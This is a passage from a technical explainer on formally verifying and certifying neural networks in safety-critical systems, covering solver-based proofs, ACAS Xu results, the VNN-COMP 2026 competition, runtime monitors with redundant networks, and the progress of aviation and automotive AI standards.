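This line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. With l = −1 and u = 1, it gives h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1) / 2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1) / 2. When the tool adds the two bounds, x₁ and x₂ cancel, leaving y ≤ 1. On larger networks the lines are rarely this exact, so tools combine them with splitting.

### Handing the problem to a solver

Engineers can also translate the whole network into constraints for a general-purpose solver. In a mixed-integer encoding, each neuron gets an extra variable that must be 0 (inactive) or 1 (active). For h₁, with the variable a₁, the constraints are

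- h₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ x₁ − x₂
- h₁ ≤ a₁
- h₁ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 1 − a₁.

The constraints force h₁ to equal x₁ − x₂ if a₁ = 1, and 0 if a₁ = 0. After adding the same constraints for h₂, the engineer asks the solver for the largest possible y. The solver returns 1, which proves the property. The network reaches this maximum at, for example, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines logical reasoning about cases with arithmetic. It takes the network and the condition y > 1 and looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. Suppose it first tries the case where h₁ is active and h₂ is inactive. Then x₁ − x₂ > 1, so x₁ must be greater than 1, which contradicts the input range. The solver rejects this case and tries the next. Good solvers also record why a case failed, so they can skip others that would fail for the same reason.

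### Why the number of cases grows so fast

Each neuron can be active or inactive, so n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations. The steering network has four combinations, although two occur only when x₁ = x₂. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and no computer could go through them all.

Tools avoid most of this work in two ways. First, they don't split on neurons that can't change sign, and within a small region of inputs there are many of these. For example, if x₁ is between 0.6 and 1 and x₂ is between 0 and 0.4, then h₁ is always active and h₂ is always inactive, so neither needs a split. Second, they recalculate the bounds after every split and drop a case as soon as the bounds prove the property there. This procedure, called branch and bound, still takes exponential time in the worst case, but small regions are usually much easier than large ones.

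Splitting inputs has a similar limit. Halving every input once gives 4 boxes for the steering network and 32 for a network with five inputs. For the airport sign detector, which has 49,152 inputs, it would give 2⁴⁹¹⁵² boxes.

The difficulty also depends on how the network is written. One set of competition problems comes from ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more neurons that can change sign. The two best tools in the 2026 competition decided all 120 of these problems, but another decided only 27.5%.

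### Reading the answer

| Answer | What it means | What the engineer does next |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | No input in the stated region violates the property, if the tool is correct | Checks the region and the property against the requirement, and justifies the assumptions |
| Counterexample | The tool has found an input that violates the property | Runs it on the inference model, then asks whether it can occur in operation |
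| Timeout or unknown | Nothing about whether the property holds | Divides the region, tries another tool, or records the region as unproved and protects it by other means |

Suppose the engineers tighten the limit on the wheels to 18 degrees, so y may be at most 0.9. The tool returns the counterexample x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where y = 1. Here the cart touches a shelf on one side and has plenty of room on the other. If that can happen, the engineers have to change the network or limit its output in the steering code. If something else keeps carts away from the shelves, they can exclude such readings from the region, but someone must then justify the assumption that these readings won't occur.

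A timeout is the result engineers are most likely to misread. After a tool has searched for hours without finding a counterexample, they may feel that the property is probably true. But there may be a counterexample in the part the tool had not reached, so an assessor should count the property as unproved after any timeout.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Much of this research has used ACAS Xu, the uncrewed-aircraft version of the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems. As in PYCASX, the networks replace lookup tables of advice that take up too much memory.

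The test set consists of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 weights and biases. Each network has five inputs that describe the two aircraft and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. The system chooses the advice with the lowest output. A property might be that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest output if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers can write the condition in full by expressing "straight ahead" and "approaching" as ranges for the five inputs.

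Reluplex, published in 2017, was the first SMT solver designed for deep networks, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Reluplex's developers used it to check ten properties of these networks. The checks took between seconds and days, and some didn't finish. The same researchers later built a successor, Marabou, and checked the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. These 186 problems are now a standard test.

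In the 2026 competition, three tools decided all 186 cases, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. Faster hardware probably accounts for part of the gain. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, so the network violates the property in a quarter of the cases. Someone who hears that researchers have "verified" the ACAS Xu networks should therefore ask which properties they proved, and for which networks.

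Even a network that satisfied all ten properties could give bad advice in situations the properties don't cover. Christensen and colleagues point out that researchers had used formal methods to check selected properties, but not to show that a network agrees with the original table everywhere.

### Checking every possible input

Christensen and colleagues use a method called Safety Nets, which an earlier group introduced, to check for complete agreement. They work with two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, one for horizontal and one for vertical advice. Each comes with a table that gives the right advice for every point on a grid of situations.

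1. They train the networks on the complete table.
2. They run the networks on every grid point and compare the advice with the table.
3. They store each point where a network is wrong, with the right advice, in a small lookup table.
4. In operation, the software rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and looks there first. It uses the network only if the point isn't in the lookup table.

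| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points for each network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points in all | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Network correct, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points in the lookup table | About 7,500 | About 814,000 |
| Errors left on the grid | 0 | 0 |
| Memory for networks and lookup tables | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

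On an ordinary processor, the finished systems take about 20 and 46 microseconds per answer. At that speed, sweeping the whole grid would take less than a minute for horizontal advice and about half an hour for vertical advice.

The team trained and tested the network on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake. It is acceptable here because the network only stores a known table in less space and never receives an unfamiliar input.

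The saving in space is less certain. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 GiB or more that ACAS X needs, but their grids are much smaller than the real ones. Since the software needs only the advice at each grid point, a plain list with one byte per point would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the Safety Nets in both cases. The team estimates that a more compact lookup table would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB. Compression would matter much more at full scale, with up to 1.2 billion points for one network, but nobody has yet shown how many errors would remain.

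The guarantee also covers only the grid points. In the horizontal system, neighbouring points differ by 9 degrees in bearing and, at long range, by up to 8,000 feet in distance. The original systems interpolate between points, while this one gives the advice for the nearest point, and somebody still has to show that using the nearest point is good enough.

The earlier group, whose work Christensen and colleagues summarise, avoided this gap. It divided a smaller version of the problem into 304,000 boxes and used proof tools to check each whole box, including the space between grid points. Any box the tools couldn't confirm went into the lookup table. This handles timeouts well, because the software never uses the network where its behaviour is unproved.

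Engineers can use an exhaustive sweep only if the network has few inputs, each with a limited number of values, and they know the right answer for every combination. Ten inputs with 50 values each have about 10¹⁷ combinations, and at 46 microseconds per combination a sweep would take more than 140,000 years. A sweep therefore suits networks that replace a table or a slow conventional algorithm. It can't work for the warehouse detector because there are far too many possible pictures and no list of right answers.

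### How far the tools reach in 2026

Researchers compare their tools every year in the competition VNN-COMP, where each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, 24 of them in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in that track, or 94%. The table shows its results on some of the sets.

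| Task of the network | Weights and biases | Inputs | Problems | Decided by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a drone stable | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% |
| Advise aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Predict the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% |
| Classify small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Classify small photographs with a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62% |
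| Classify large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

The last two rows show that network size is a poor guide to difficulty. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain calculations that are harder to bound than ReLU. In some VGG-16 problems, only one pixel may change, so the region is very small even though the network is huge.

The 94% total does not predict results on a new project. One set of easy sentence-classification problems makes up almost a third of the track, and without it the figure is 91%. The people who propose problems also select them. For the set of photographs in 100 classes, they left out problems that a simple method could prove. The proposers of another set deliberately included problems that the winner had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds, and the winner decided 63% of that set in the competition.

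In safety work, wrong answers matter more than unsolved problems. The organisers counted 1,135 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Of these, 955 came from Agate, an early-stage tool whose developer blames a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and the winner had one.

A false proof is harder to expose than a false counterexample, which anyone can run and see fail. The organisers accept a claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so their count may miss some false proofs. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the winner proved only 123. The proposers of this set had removed the pictures for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound tools. The competition can't establish whether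 ACT's result reflects a real advance or a fault.

To find such faults, researchers also build networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. A tool that claims to prove a property with a known counterexample must be wrong. The winner's only wrong answer was on one of these networks. A project can test its own tool in the same way before relying on it.

An assessor should also ask how a tool reaches a result of "proved". SobolBox, which took part in 2026, samples many inputs, searches near the extreme outputs and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", so they aren't proofs. Two other tools include a method that gives only a probability.

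The tool in second place, Vibecheck, decided 3,108 problems and had no wrong answers in the main track. Its developers made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. This shows how quickly a second tool can now be built to cross-check results, but getting no wrong answers on public problems does not replace an inspection of the code. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

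### Proofs about real numbers, products that round

Most proofs about networks assume that weights and inputs are real numbers and that arithmetic is exact. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and rounds after each step. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, stress that a tool that proves properties only for exact arithmetic must make this limitation explicit. They conclude from the aviation industry's use of formal methods that tools for safety-critical software should also be sound for floating-point calculations.

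Rounding can push a sum past a limit that a tool has proved, as when a neuron adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and gets slightly more than 0.6. The steering network doesn't have this problem, because its exact differences never exceed 1 and the computer can store 1 exactly, so rounding can't push them above 1.

Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit. In the common 32-bit format, each step adds a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs and the absolute values of its input-weight products add up to 50, the total error is at most about 1,000 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × 50 = 0.003. Later layers may enlarge this error, so engineers have to track it through to the output. If it grows to 0.01 there, they should prove y ≤ 0.99 to claim y ≤ 1. Some tools include rounding in their own bounds. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the competition, say it does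 this on ordinary processors, but they don't claim the same for graphics processors.

Rounding has also caused trouble in the competition. Until 2025, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the permitted range, and the organisers run the network on it themselves, using a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses the limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict in such borderline cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

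The relevant software in a product is the inference model that runs on its processor. Quantisation can change a network's decisions, so a proof about the trained model doesn't prove the same property for the converted one. Engineers should either prove the property for the converted model or prove that the two models' outputs never differ by more than a stated amount. The 2026 version of the competition's format allows properties that involve several networks, which makes the second option easier to write down.

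### Whether a proved property verifies the requirement

For the steering network, the answer is yes, because the requirement limits the angle of the wheels, the angle depends only on y, and the proof covers every reading the sensors can deliver. If the scaling code and the steering code work as described, no cart will turn its wheels by more than 20 degrees. In the terms used for ordinary software, the network refines this requirement.

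Proving that y ≤ 1 does not show that the network steers well. A network that always outputs 0 also satisfies this property, but its carts would run into the shelves. Each requirement needs its own property and proof, so the engineers must also prove, for example, that y is at least 0.5 whenever the two readings differ by 0.5 or more.

The same approach works for other networks with a few meaningful inputs. For the network that predicts the remaining life of an aircraft part, Collins Aerospace supplied three kinds of property. Small changes in the sensor data must not change the prediction much, certain shifts in the data must move the prediction in one direction, and given ranges of input must lead to a prediction in an expected range. An engineer can link each property to a maintenance requirement. Seven tools decided all 62 problems and found 17 violations.

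When a network controls a moving machine, the machine's safety rarely depends on a single output. The drone problems in the competition therefore combine the controller with a model of how the drone moves, and the property to be proved is that the drone returns to a stable position. The model is a small trained network that only approximates the physics, so the proof is valid for the real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

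Vision is different because nobody can write "a person is in the zone" as a condition on pixels. Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take one picture x⁰ that the network classifies correctly and show that its answer stays the same if every pixel changes by no more than ε:

if |xᵢ − xᵢ⁰| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, then the network gives x and x⁰ the same class.

With ε = 1/255, a value used for the vision transformers, each pixel may become brighter or darker by one step out of 255. When a person in a dark jacket moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels at the edge of the jacket can change by 100 steps or more. The proof doesn't cover that movement, although the requirement does. Another set of problems starts from real camera movements but permits only tiny ones, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

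A robustness proof also depends on the original label and doesn't cover pictures that nobody chose. If the labellers all marked a zone containing a plastic bag as empty, a tool can prove that the detector ignores the bag under every small change of brightness. A detector that looks for yellow vests can pass every robustness proof if everyone in the chosen pictures wears one.

Networks trained specifically for robustness give an idea of the present limits. One of them sorts small photographs into ten classes and gets 83.5% of the test pictures right. For 66% of the test pictures, its answer is right and a tool can prove that it stays right under changes of up to 2/255. Both figures are far too low for a safety function, and the proofs don't help with the 16.5% that the network gets wrong even without any changes.

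Robustness proofs are still a useful supplement to tests. A counterexample is a real picture, almost identical to a familiar one, that makes the network change its answer. Many counterexamples under one condition, such as dim light, suggest that the team needs more data for that condition. In a compliance table, however, an assessor should list a robustness proof as evidence of stability, not as verification of the requirement to detect people.

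Some researchers make vision problems more like control problems by placing an image generator in front of the network. In one set of problems, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The combined network has only five inputs, and engineers can require the estimate to stay close to the distance given to the generator. The best tools decided 20 of the 21 problems, proving the property in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12. The proofs cover every picture that the generator can produce from inputs within the stated ranges. They don't cover a vehicle half hidden by fog if the generator never produces one, so the developer has to show with real pictures that the generator leaves out nothing that matters.

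## Designing the system so that the checks apply, and what regulators accept

No tool can prove that the warehouse detector finds people, because nobody can write that requirement as a condition on pixels. But engineers can change the system around the detector. They can give the detector a role minor enough that the standard doesn't require the checks it would fail. They can also add conventional parts that they can trace to requirements and prove correct, and make the system's safety depend on those parts.

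### Giving the network a minor role

DO-178C bases the amount of checking on the harm a failure could do, so the same network can require much more checking in one product than in another. Dmitriev and colleagues describe three possible uses for their airport sign detector.

| Use | Who or what acts on the output | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Show detected signs to the pilots | The pilots, who still watch the airport themselves | D |
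| Warn or brake when the aircraft crosses a holding position without clearance | The crew or the brakes | C |
| Support taxiing without a pilot | The system that steers the aircraft | B or A, depending on the aircraft |

Level D doesn't require anyone to produce or check low-level requirements, so nobody has to explain the network's weights. Dmitriev and colleagues reviewed the level D objectives and concluded that a developer can meet them all for a network with frozen weights. The network is no easier to understand, but the standard allows this because a failure would do little harm.

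A developer can't choose level D, because the safety assessment determines the level. Suppose the warehouse detector only highlights people on a guard's screen, and the guard sounds the siren. The assessment may assume that the guard watches the zone and would notice a person the detector missed. But after a month without a miss, the guard may look up only when the screen highlights something, and a miss would then do as much harm as in the automatic alarm. An assessor should ask for evidence that people who use the system every day still notice its mistakes in time.

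Collins Aerospace took the level D route with its Recommended Cruise Level function, the small network that suggests cruising altitudes. The pilot decides whether to follow a suggestion. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe it as a deliberate low-risk trial of how to certify a network. Collins sent the FAA a paper on the network's design and ODD, its training data and process, and its test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how to show compliance and recorded the method in an approved issue paper, the document the FAA uses for questions that existing rules don't settle.

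The issue paper covers several of the FAA's minimum standards for aircraft equipment, but only for this function. It establishes what evidence Collins must supply, but is not a finding that a product complies. The function was also an easy case because engineers can compare the network with a conventional algorithm on any input. Its acceptance is therefore weak evidence that the FAA would accept a detector that works from camera images.

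### Putting conventional parts around the network

Engineers could have kept the self-steering cart's wheels within 20 degrees without proving anything about the network. One more line in the steering code is enough:

`y = min(1, max(0, y))`

The code now turns the wheels by at most 20 degrees, whatever number the network returns. The line that sets this limit can be traced to a requirement and has a short proof. It is a simple safety monitor, a conventional component that checks a network's output and blocks or corrects any output that fails a test. In aviation, the ASTM standard F3269 covers such designs under the name run-time assurance.

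| Conventional part | What engineers can prove | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the output | The wheels never turn too far | Bad steering within the limit |
| Second sensor, such as a light barrier | The siren sounds when something breaks the beam | Anything that enters without breaking the beam |
| Table of corrections, as in Safety Nets | The answer is right at every grid point | Errors between the points |
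| Filter on the input | The network receives only pictures that pass the filter's test | Unfamiliar pictures that pass the test |
| Comparison with another network | The output passes only if both networks agree | Errors that both networks make |

A part such as the light barrier can remove an assumption from a proof. The earlier proof of the warehouse deadline depended on the detector always recognising an obstacle. Suppose a barrier across the entrance reports an obstacle within 0.1 seconds, and the alarm stage sounds the siren if either the barrier or the detector reports something. The alarm stage needs up to 0.5 seconds and the siren 0.1, so the siren sounds within 0.7 seconds of an obstacle breaking the beam. This proof doesn't depend on the detector, which can cause a false alarm but can't stop the barrier from triggering the siren.

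The proof covers only what the barrier can sense. If someone climbs into the zone over a shelf, their safety still depends on the network. A reviewer should therefore list the hazards and note which part of the system deals with each. If only the network deals with a hazard, the monitor has not reduced the evidence required for the network.

### Two networks that check each other

No simple sensor can read an airport sign, so Dmitriev and colleagues used a second neural network to check the first. One network, YOLOv2, finds signs in a single pass and uses a base network of 19 layers. The other, Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that may contain a sign, then examines them, using a base network of 50 layers. Different people built the two networks in different programming languages and trained them on pictures from different flight simulators. The requirements also call for different hardware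 and different testers.

Each network draws a box around the sign and names the kind of sign. The safety monitor passes on YOLOv2's answer if both networks name the same kind and their boxes overlap enough. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. It measures the overlap by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box.

Two identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. If two boxes are 10 pixels wide and 10 high, and one is shifted 5 pixels to the right of the other, they share 50 pixels and together cover 150, so their IoU is 0.33.

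The average IoU on test pictures was 0.66. The team set the threshold at 0.32 so that the output would be available more than 95% of the time. They also fitted a standard curve, a beta distribution, to the measured values. The table shows the effects of other thresholds, calculated from that curve.

| Threshold | Largest sideways shift between equal boxes | Pairs of boxes that the monitor would block |
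|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 52% of the width | 2% |
| 0.39 | 44% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 15% |
| 0.70 | 18% | 56% |

By this calculation, a threshold of 0.39 would also have kept the output available about 95% of the time. The team's lower threshold may leave room for cases in which the networks disagree about the kind of sign. The team chose the threshold for availability, which does not measure how many wrong answers get through. To measure that, testers need to count how many of YOLOv2's errors the monitor blocks at each threshold, using pictures that YOLOv2 gets wrong.

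The monitor is ordinary software, so engineers can trace its requirements, inspect its code and prove that it never passes on a pair of boxes below the threshold. It should meet the level required of the whole system, because no later part would catch its mistakes.

The assurance levels of the networks are more doubtful. Dmitriev and colleagues develop each network to level D and claim level C for the system, arguing that two dissimilar parts are unlikely to fail together. Developers of conventional systems use this argument too. But Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a lower level merely because a network is part of a larger system, and that the FAA did not allow Collins a lower level either. If a regulator applied that rule here, each network would have to meet level C by itself, and the team would need another way to meet the objectives it justified by the architecture.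 An applicant should settle this with the regulator before building a second network. The sign detector is a research system, and the claim that it could be certified at level C is the team's own.

### How often two networks fail together

The argument for two networks depends on one number, the chance that one is wrong when the other is wrong:

P(both wrong) = P(A wrong) × P(B wrong, given that A is wrong).

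Suppose networks A and B are each wrong on 1% of pictures. If their errors are independent, B is wrong on 1% of the pictures that A gets wrong, so both fail on 1 picture in 10,000. If B is wrong on 10% of the pictures that A gets wrong, both fail on 1 in 1,000. The system then fails ten times as often as a developer who assumed independence would expect, although each network still has the 1% error rate measured in its own tests.

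A developer can check this with a small test. On 10,000 labelled pictures, each network would make about 100 errors. If the errors are independent, both networks should fail on the same picture about 100 × 100 / 10,000 = 1 time. Ten shared failures would be clear evidence against independence. The study of the sign detector doesn't report such a count. Faster R-CNN reached an average precision of 100% on its own test pictures, so the team would have needed harder pictures to produce errors they could compare.

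Research on other systems gives little reason to assume that failures will be independent. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 people separately write programs to the same specification, then ran every program on a million tests. At least two programs failed together on more than 1,200 of the tests, far more than would be expected if they failed independently. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) that networks trained to classify photographs tend to fail on the same pictures, whatever their architecture. Those networks had learned from the same collection of photographs, so separate training data might reduce the overlap.

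Separate data doesn't help if every dataset lacks the same condition. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) gives test results for five networks of the same design that estimate an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from a simulated camera image. The table shows their average squared error, where lower is better.

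| Training pictures | Error on the same kind of picture | Error on night pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| All four | 2.7 to 3.7 by day | 15.7 |

The networks trained on morning, afternoon and overcast pictures had no pictures in common, but all three did badly on night pictures. Even the networks trained on night pictures did much worse on them than the others did on daytime pictures. If a developer paired the morning network with the afternoon one, both would do badly at night despite their separate datasets. The figures are averages, so they don't show whether the networks would make the same wrong estimate or different ones that a monitor could catch.

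The two sign detectors use different simulators but the same data requirements, which list the airports, weather and distances to cover. If dirt on the lens is missing from that list, neither team had a reason to include it. In the warehouse, two teams could photograph different people on different days and still produce two networks that detect yellow vests. Someone should therefore write the data requirements for the second network without copying the first set, and the testers should include conditions that appear in neither set.

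### What the system does when the networks disagree

A monitor can only block an answer, and whether that helps depends on what the system does next. Suppose each warehouse network misses 1% of people and raises a false alarm on 1% of pictures of an empty zone. The designer can set the siren to sound when either network reports a person, or only when both do.

| Rule | Misses, if errors are independent | Misses, if a tenth are shared | False alarms, if errors are independent |
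|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Siren if either reports a person | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 50 |
| Siren only if both report a person | About 1 in 50 | About 1 in 53 | 1 in 10,000 |

Requiring agreement makes the siren miss almost twice as many people as a single network would, so the rule is right only where acting wrongly is worse than not acting. The sign detector's monitor also requires agreement, but it marks its output as invalid when the networks differ, so the crew or another system can respond. If both networks miss a sign, they agree, and the monitor does not mark the output as invalid.

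Some functions can't be stopped safely. The runway networks belong to an imagined system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline after touchdown. The hazard assessment by Paul and colleagues rates both losing the steering data and receiving wrong data as catastrophic. A monitor that only blocks wrong data would therefore still cause a catastrophic failure, because it would leave the aircraft without steering data. The system needs another source of steering data that the network's failure doesn't affect.

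### Arguing from overarching properties

None of these designs lets a developer meet the DO-178C objectives on tracing weights. The overarching properties avoid the problem by replacing the list of objectives with three claims: the written behaviour is what people want (Intent), the product behaves that way under all foreseeable operating conditions (Correctness), and anything else in the product is harmless (Innocuity).

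The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as the basis for an alternative way to certify software that doesn't fit existing standards. Paul and colleagues show how a developer might argue that the runway system, which they assume to be level A, has these properties. The FAA sponsored the work, but it isn't FAA policy.

In the imagined system, three cameras feed three networks, each behind a filter meant to stop unfamiliar pictures. A flight management system combines the networks' estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. The developer would certify these conventional parts in the usual way and use the three properties only for the networks and their filters. Paul and colleagues call this arrangement hybrid certification.

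The developer supports each property with premises, and each premise needs its own evidence. For Intent, the premises concern the requirements and whether the training data suits the operating conditions. For Correctness, they concern the training and the tests, which must use data that the network's developers haven't seen. The study's samples show why a reviewer needs to read the requirements carefully when checking Intent. The high-level requirement is that the network compute the angle between the aircraft and the centreline. It gives no permitted error, so a network that was always 20 degrees out would satisfy it. It also omits the sideways distance, which the autopilot needs as well.

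Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because it takes the place of backward tracing, which can't be done inside a network. Paul and colleagues have safety engineers start by listing every way in which the network component could contribute to an unacceptable effect, including by giving a wrong answer to an ordinary picture. For each entry, the developer must add a requirement that deals with it, either in the component or in a part further downstream. If every harmful behaviour is on the list and has an effective remedy, whatever else the network has learned does no harm.

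The argument is valid, but its conclusion holds only if the list is complete and the remedies work. Paul and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove such a list complete. In their sample remedy, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for 10 cycles in a row. If two networks make the same mistake, the three estimates don't all disagree, so the system announces nothing. None of the four sample requirements is that the networks differ from each other. The wait is also a drawback, as it was in LLR-2. At 10 cycles a second and 60 metres a second, the aircraft travels 60 metres before the announcement, and the announcement alone doesn't steer it.

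Taking this approach is still more honest than counting a traceability objective as met because a second network exists. The developer has to list the harms the design prevents, and a reviewer can challenge each entry.

### Judging the training or the trained network

Regulators disagree about which evidence matters most. EASA's learning assurance and the planned industry standard ED-324, known in the United States as ARP6983, concentrate on how the developer produced the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about this emphasis and would rather evaluate the network that goes into the product. The FAA expects applicants to write requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them.

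| Characteristic | What the applicant shows | Example for the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected ones in the data | Share of labelled pictures it gets right |
| Behaviour | What the network does inside and outside its ODD | Its output at 30 lux, below the limit of 50 |
| Expected error | A statistical estimate of the error in use | Misses per 1,000 people |
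| Level of confidence | How far one can trust the calculated output | A 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | The change in score when the picture gets slightly darker |
| Data completeness | That the data covers all valid inputs | Pictures at every light level from 50 to 1,000 lux |

The FAA's position has an obvious strength, since good records alone are not a reason to accept a network. A team can follow every step of a process, keep perfect records and still produce a network that misses one person in fifty.

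But measurements also depend on the process. If the team chose the best of 40 training runs by their test results, or if nearly identical pictures ended up in both the training and the test set, the measured error is too low. The assessor can discover either problem only from the records. Process evidence is therefore needed mainly to show that the measurements are sound, and it can't make up for a bad result.

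The FAA's terms also differ from those of ordinary software certification. The FAA defines unintended behaviour as the network's output for inputs outside the ODD. If the warehouse detector misses a visitor who is in good light but has no yellow vest, the miss is an error in the intended behaviour under this definition, because the visitor is inside the ODD. In a DO-178C review, the vest detector would be an unintended function. An applicant who reports "no unintended behaviour" should state which meaning applies.

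### What aviation regulators accept at the end of 2026

Neither the FAA nor EASA has finished a general standard for trained components. Developers agree with the regulator on the evidence case by case, through issue papers in the United States and special conditions in Europe. EASA says that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will at first accept only networks trained offline on labelled data, and none at levels A or B. The FAA also wants to start with networks that don't change in service and with less critical functions.

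The main documents had reached the following stages.

- ED-324/ARP6983: In late October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked uses are due in June 2027.
- EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07: EASA published this notice of proposed amendment on 10 November 2025, as the Czech aviation authority announced in *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which EASA drew up in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had yet to publish its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.
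- EASA's second proposal: This is to fit the general rules to each area of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) gave 2026 as the planned year, but in September AVweb still described the proposal as a future step.
- EASA's concept paper, Issue 3: EASA (2026) invited comments on a proposed version until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI and systems that may work without a person present. Like the 2024 issue, it is guidance.

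SAE and EUROCAE set up their joint committee in 2019, but ED-324 was still under development when EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) appeared in June. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), report about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, and a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited further comments from August to mid-September. Until the committee publishes a final text, a supplier who claims to follow ED-324 should give the draft number.

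The draft standard that SAE International and EUROCAE presented covers only networks trained offline on labelled data, though a later edition is meant to cover reinforcement learning. A developer can't use the draft if the safety assessment requires more than level C. It would cover the sign detector as a warning system, but not the version that helps to steer the aircraft. Even after the standard is published, regulators must recognise it before it becomes an accepted way to show compliance, as they did with DO-178C.

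### Standards and rules outside aviation

For most other industries, the starting point is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. A technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can be certified as complying with it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI components on two scales. The first describes how the system uses the component, from making safety decisions to having no possible influence on them. The second has three classes of technology, according to whether existing safety standards are enough, additional measures can fill the gaps, or no known measures can. The steering network has a direct influence on safety, but its short proof would put it near the class where existing standards are enough. The warehouse detector needs at least additional measures, and a light barrier is one way to reduce its influence on safety decisions.

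ISO and IEC planned TS 22440 as the successor that would turn this material into requirements. It was still in preparation in 2025, so citations should give the part and the stage it has reached.

Car makers have ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that are unsafe even when nothing is broken. If a detector misses a pedestrian in an unusual coat, the problem usually falls under ISO 21448. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a provisional form that ISO must later renew, convert into a full standard or withdraw.

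These documents are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. In the European Union, the AI Act will set binding duties for high-risk AI systems, but legislators have postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. A system on the market before its date is subject to these duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. Retraining a network changes all its weights, so a manufacturer should decide and record in advance which kinds of retraining it will treat as a significant change.

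## Applying the checks to general-purpose language models

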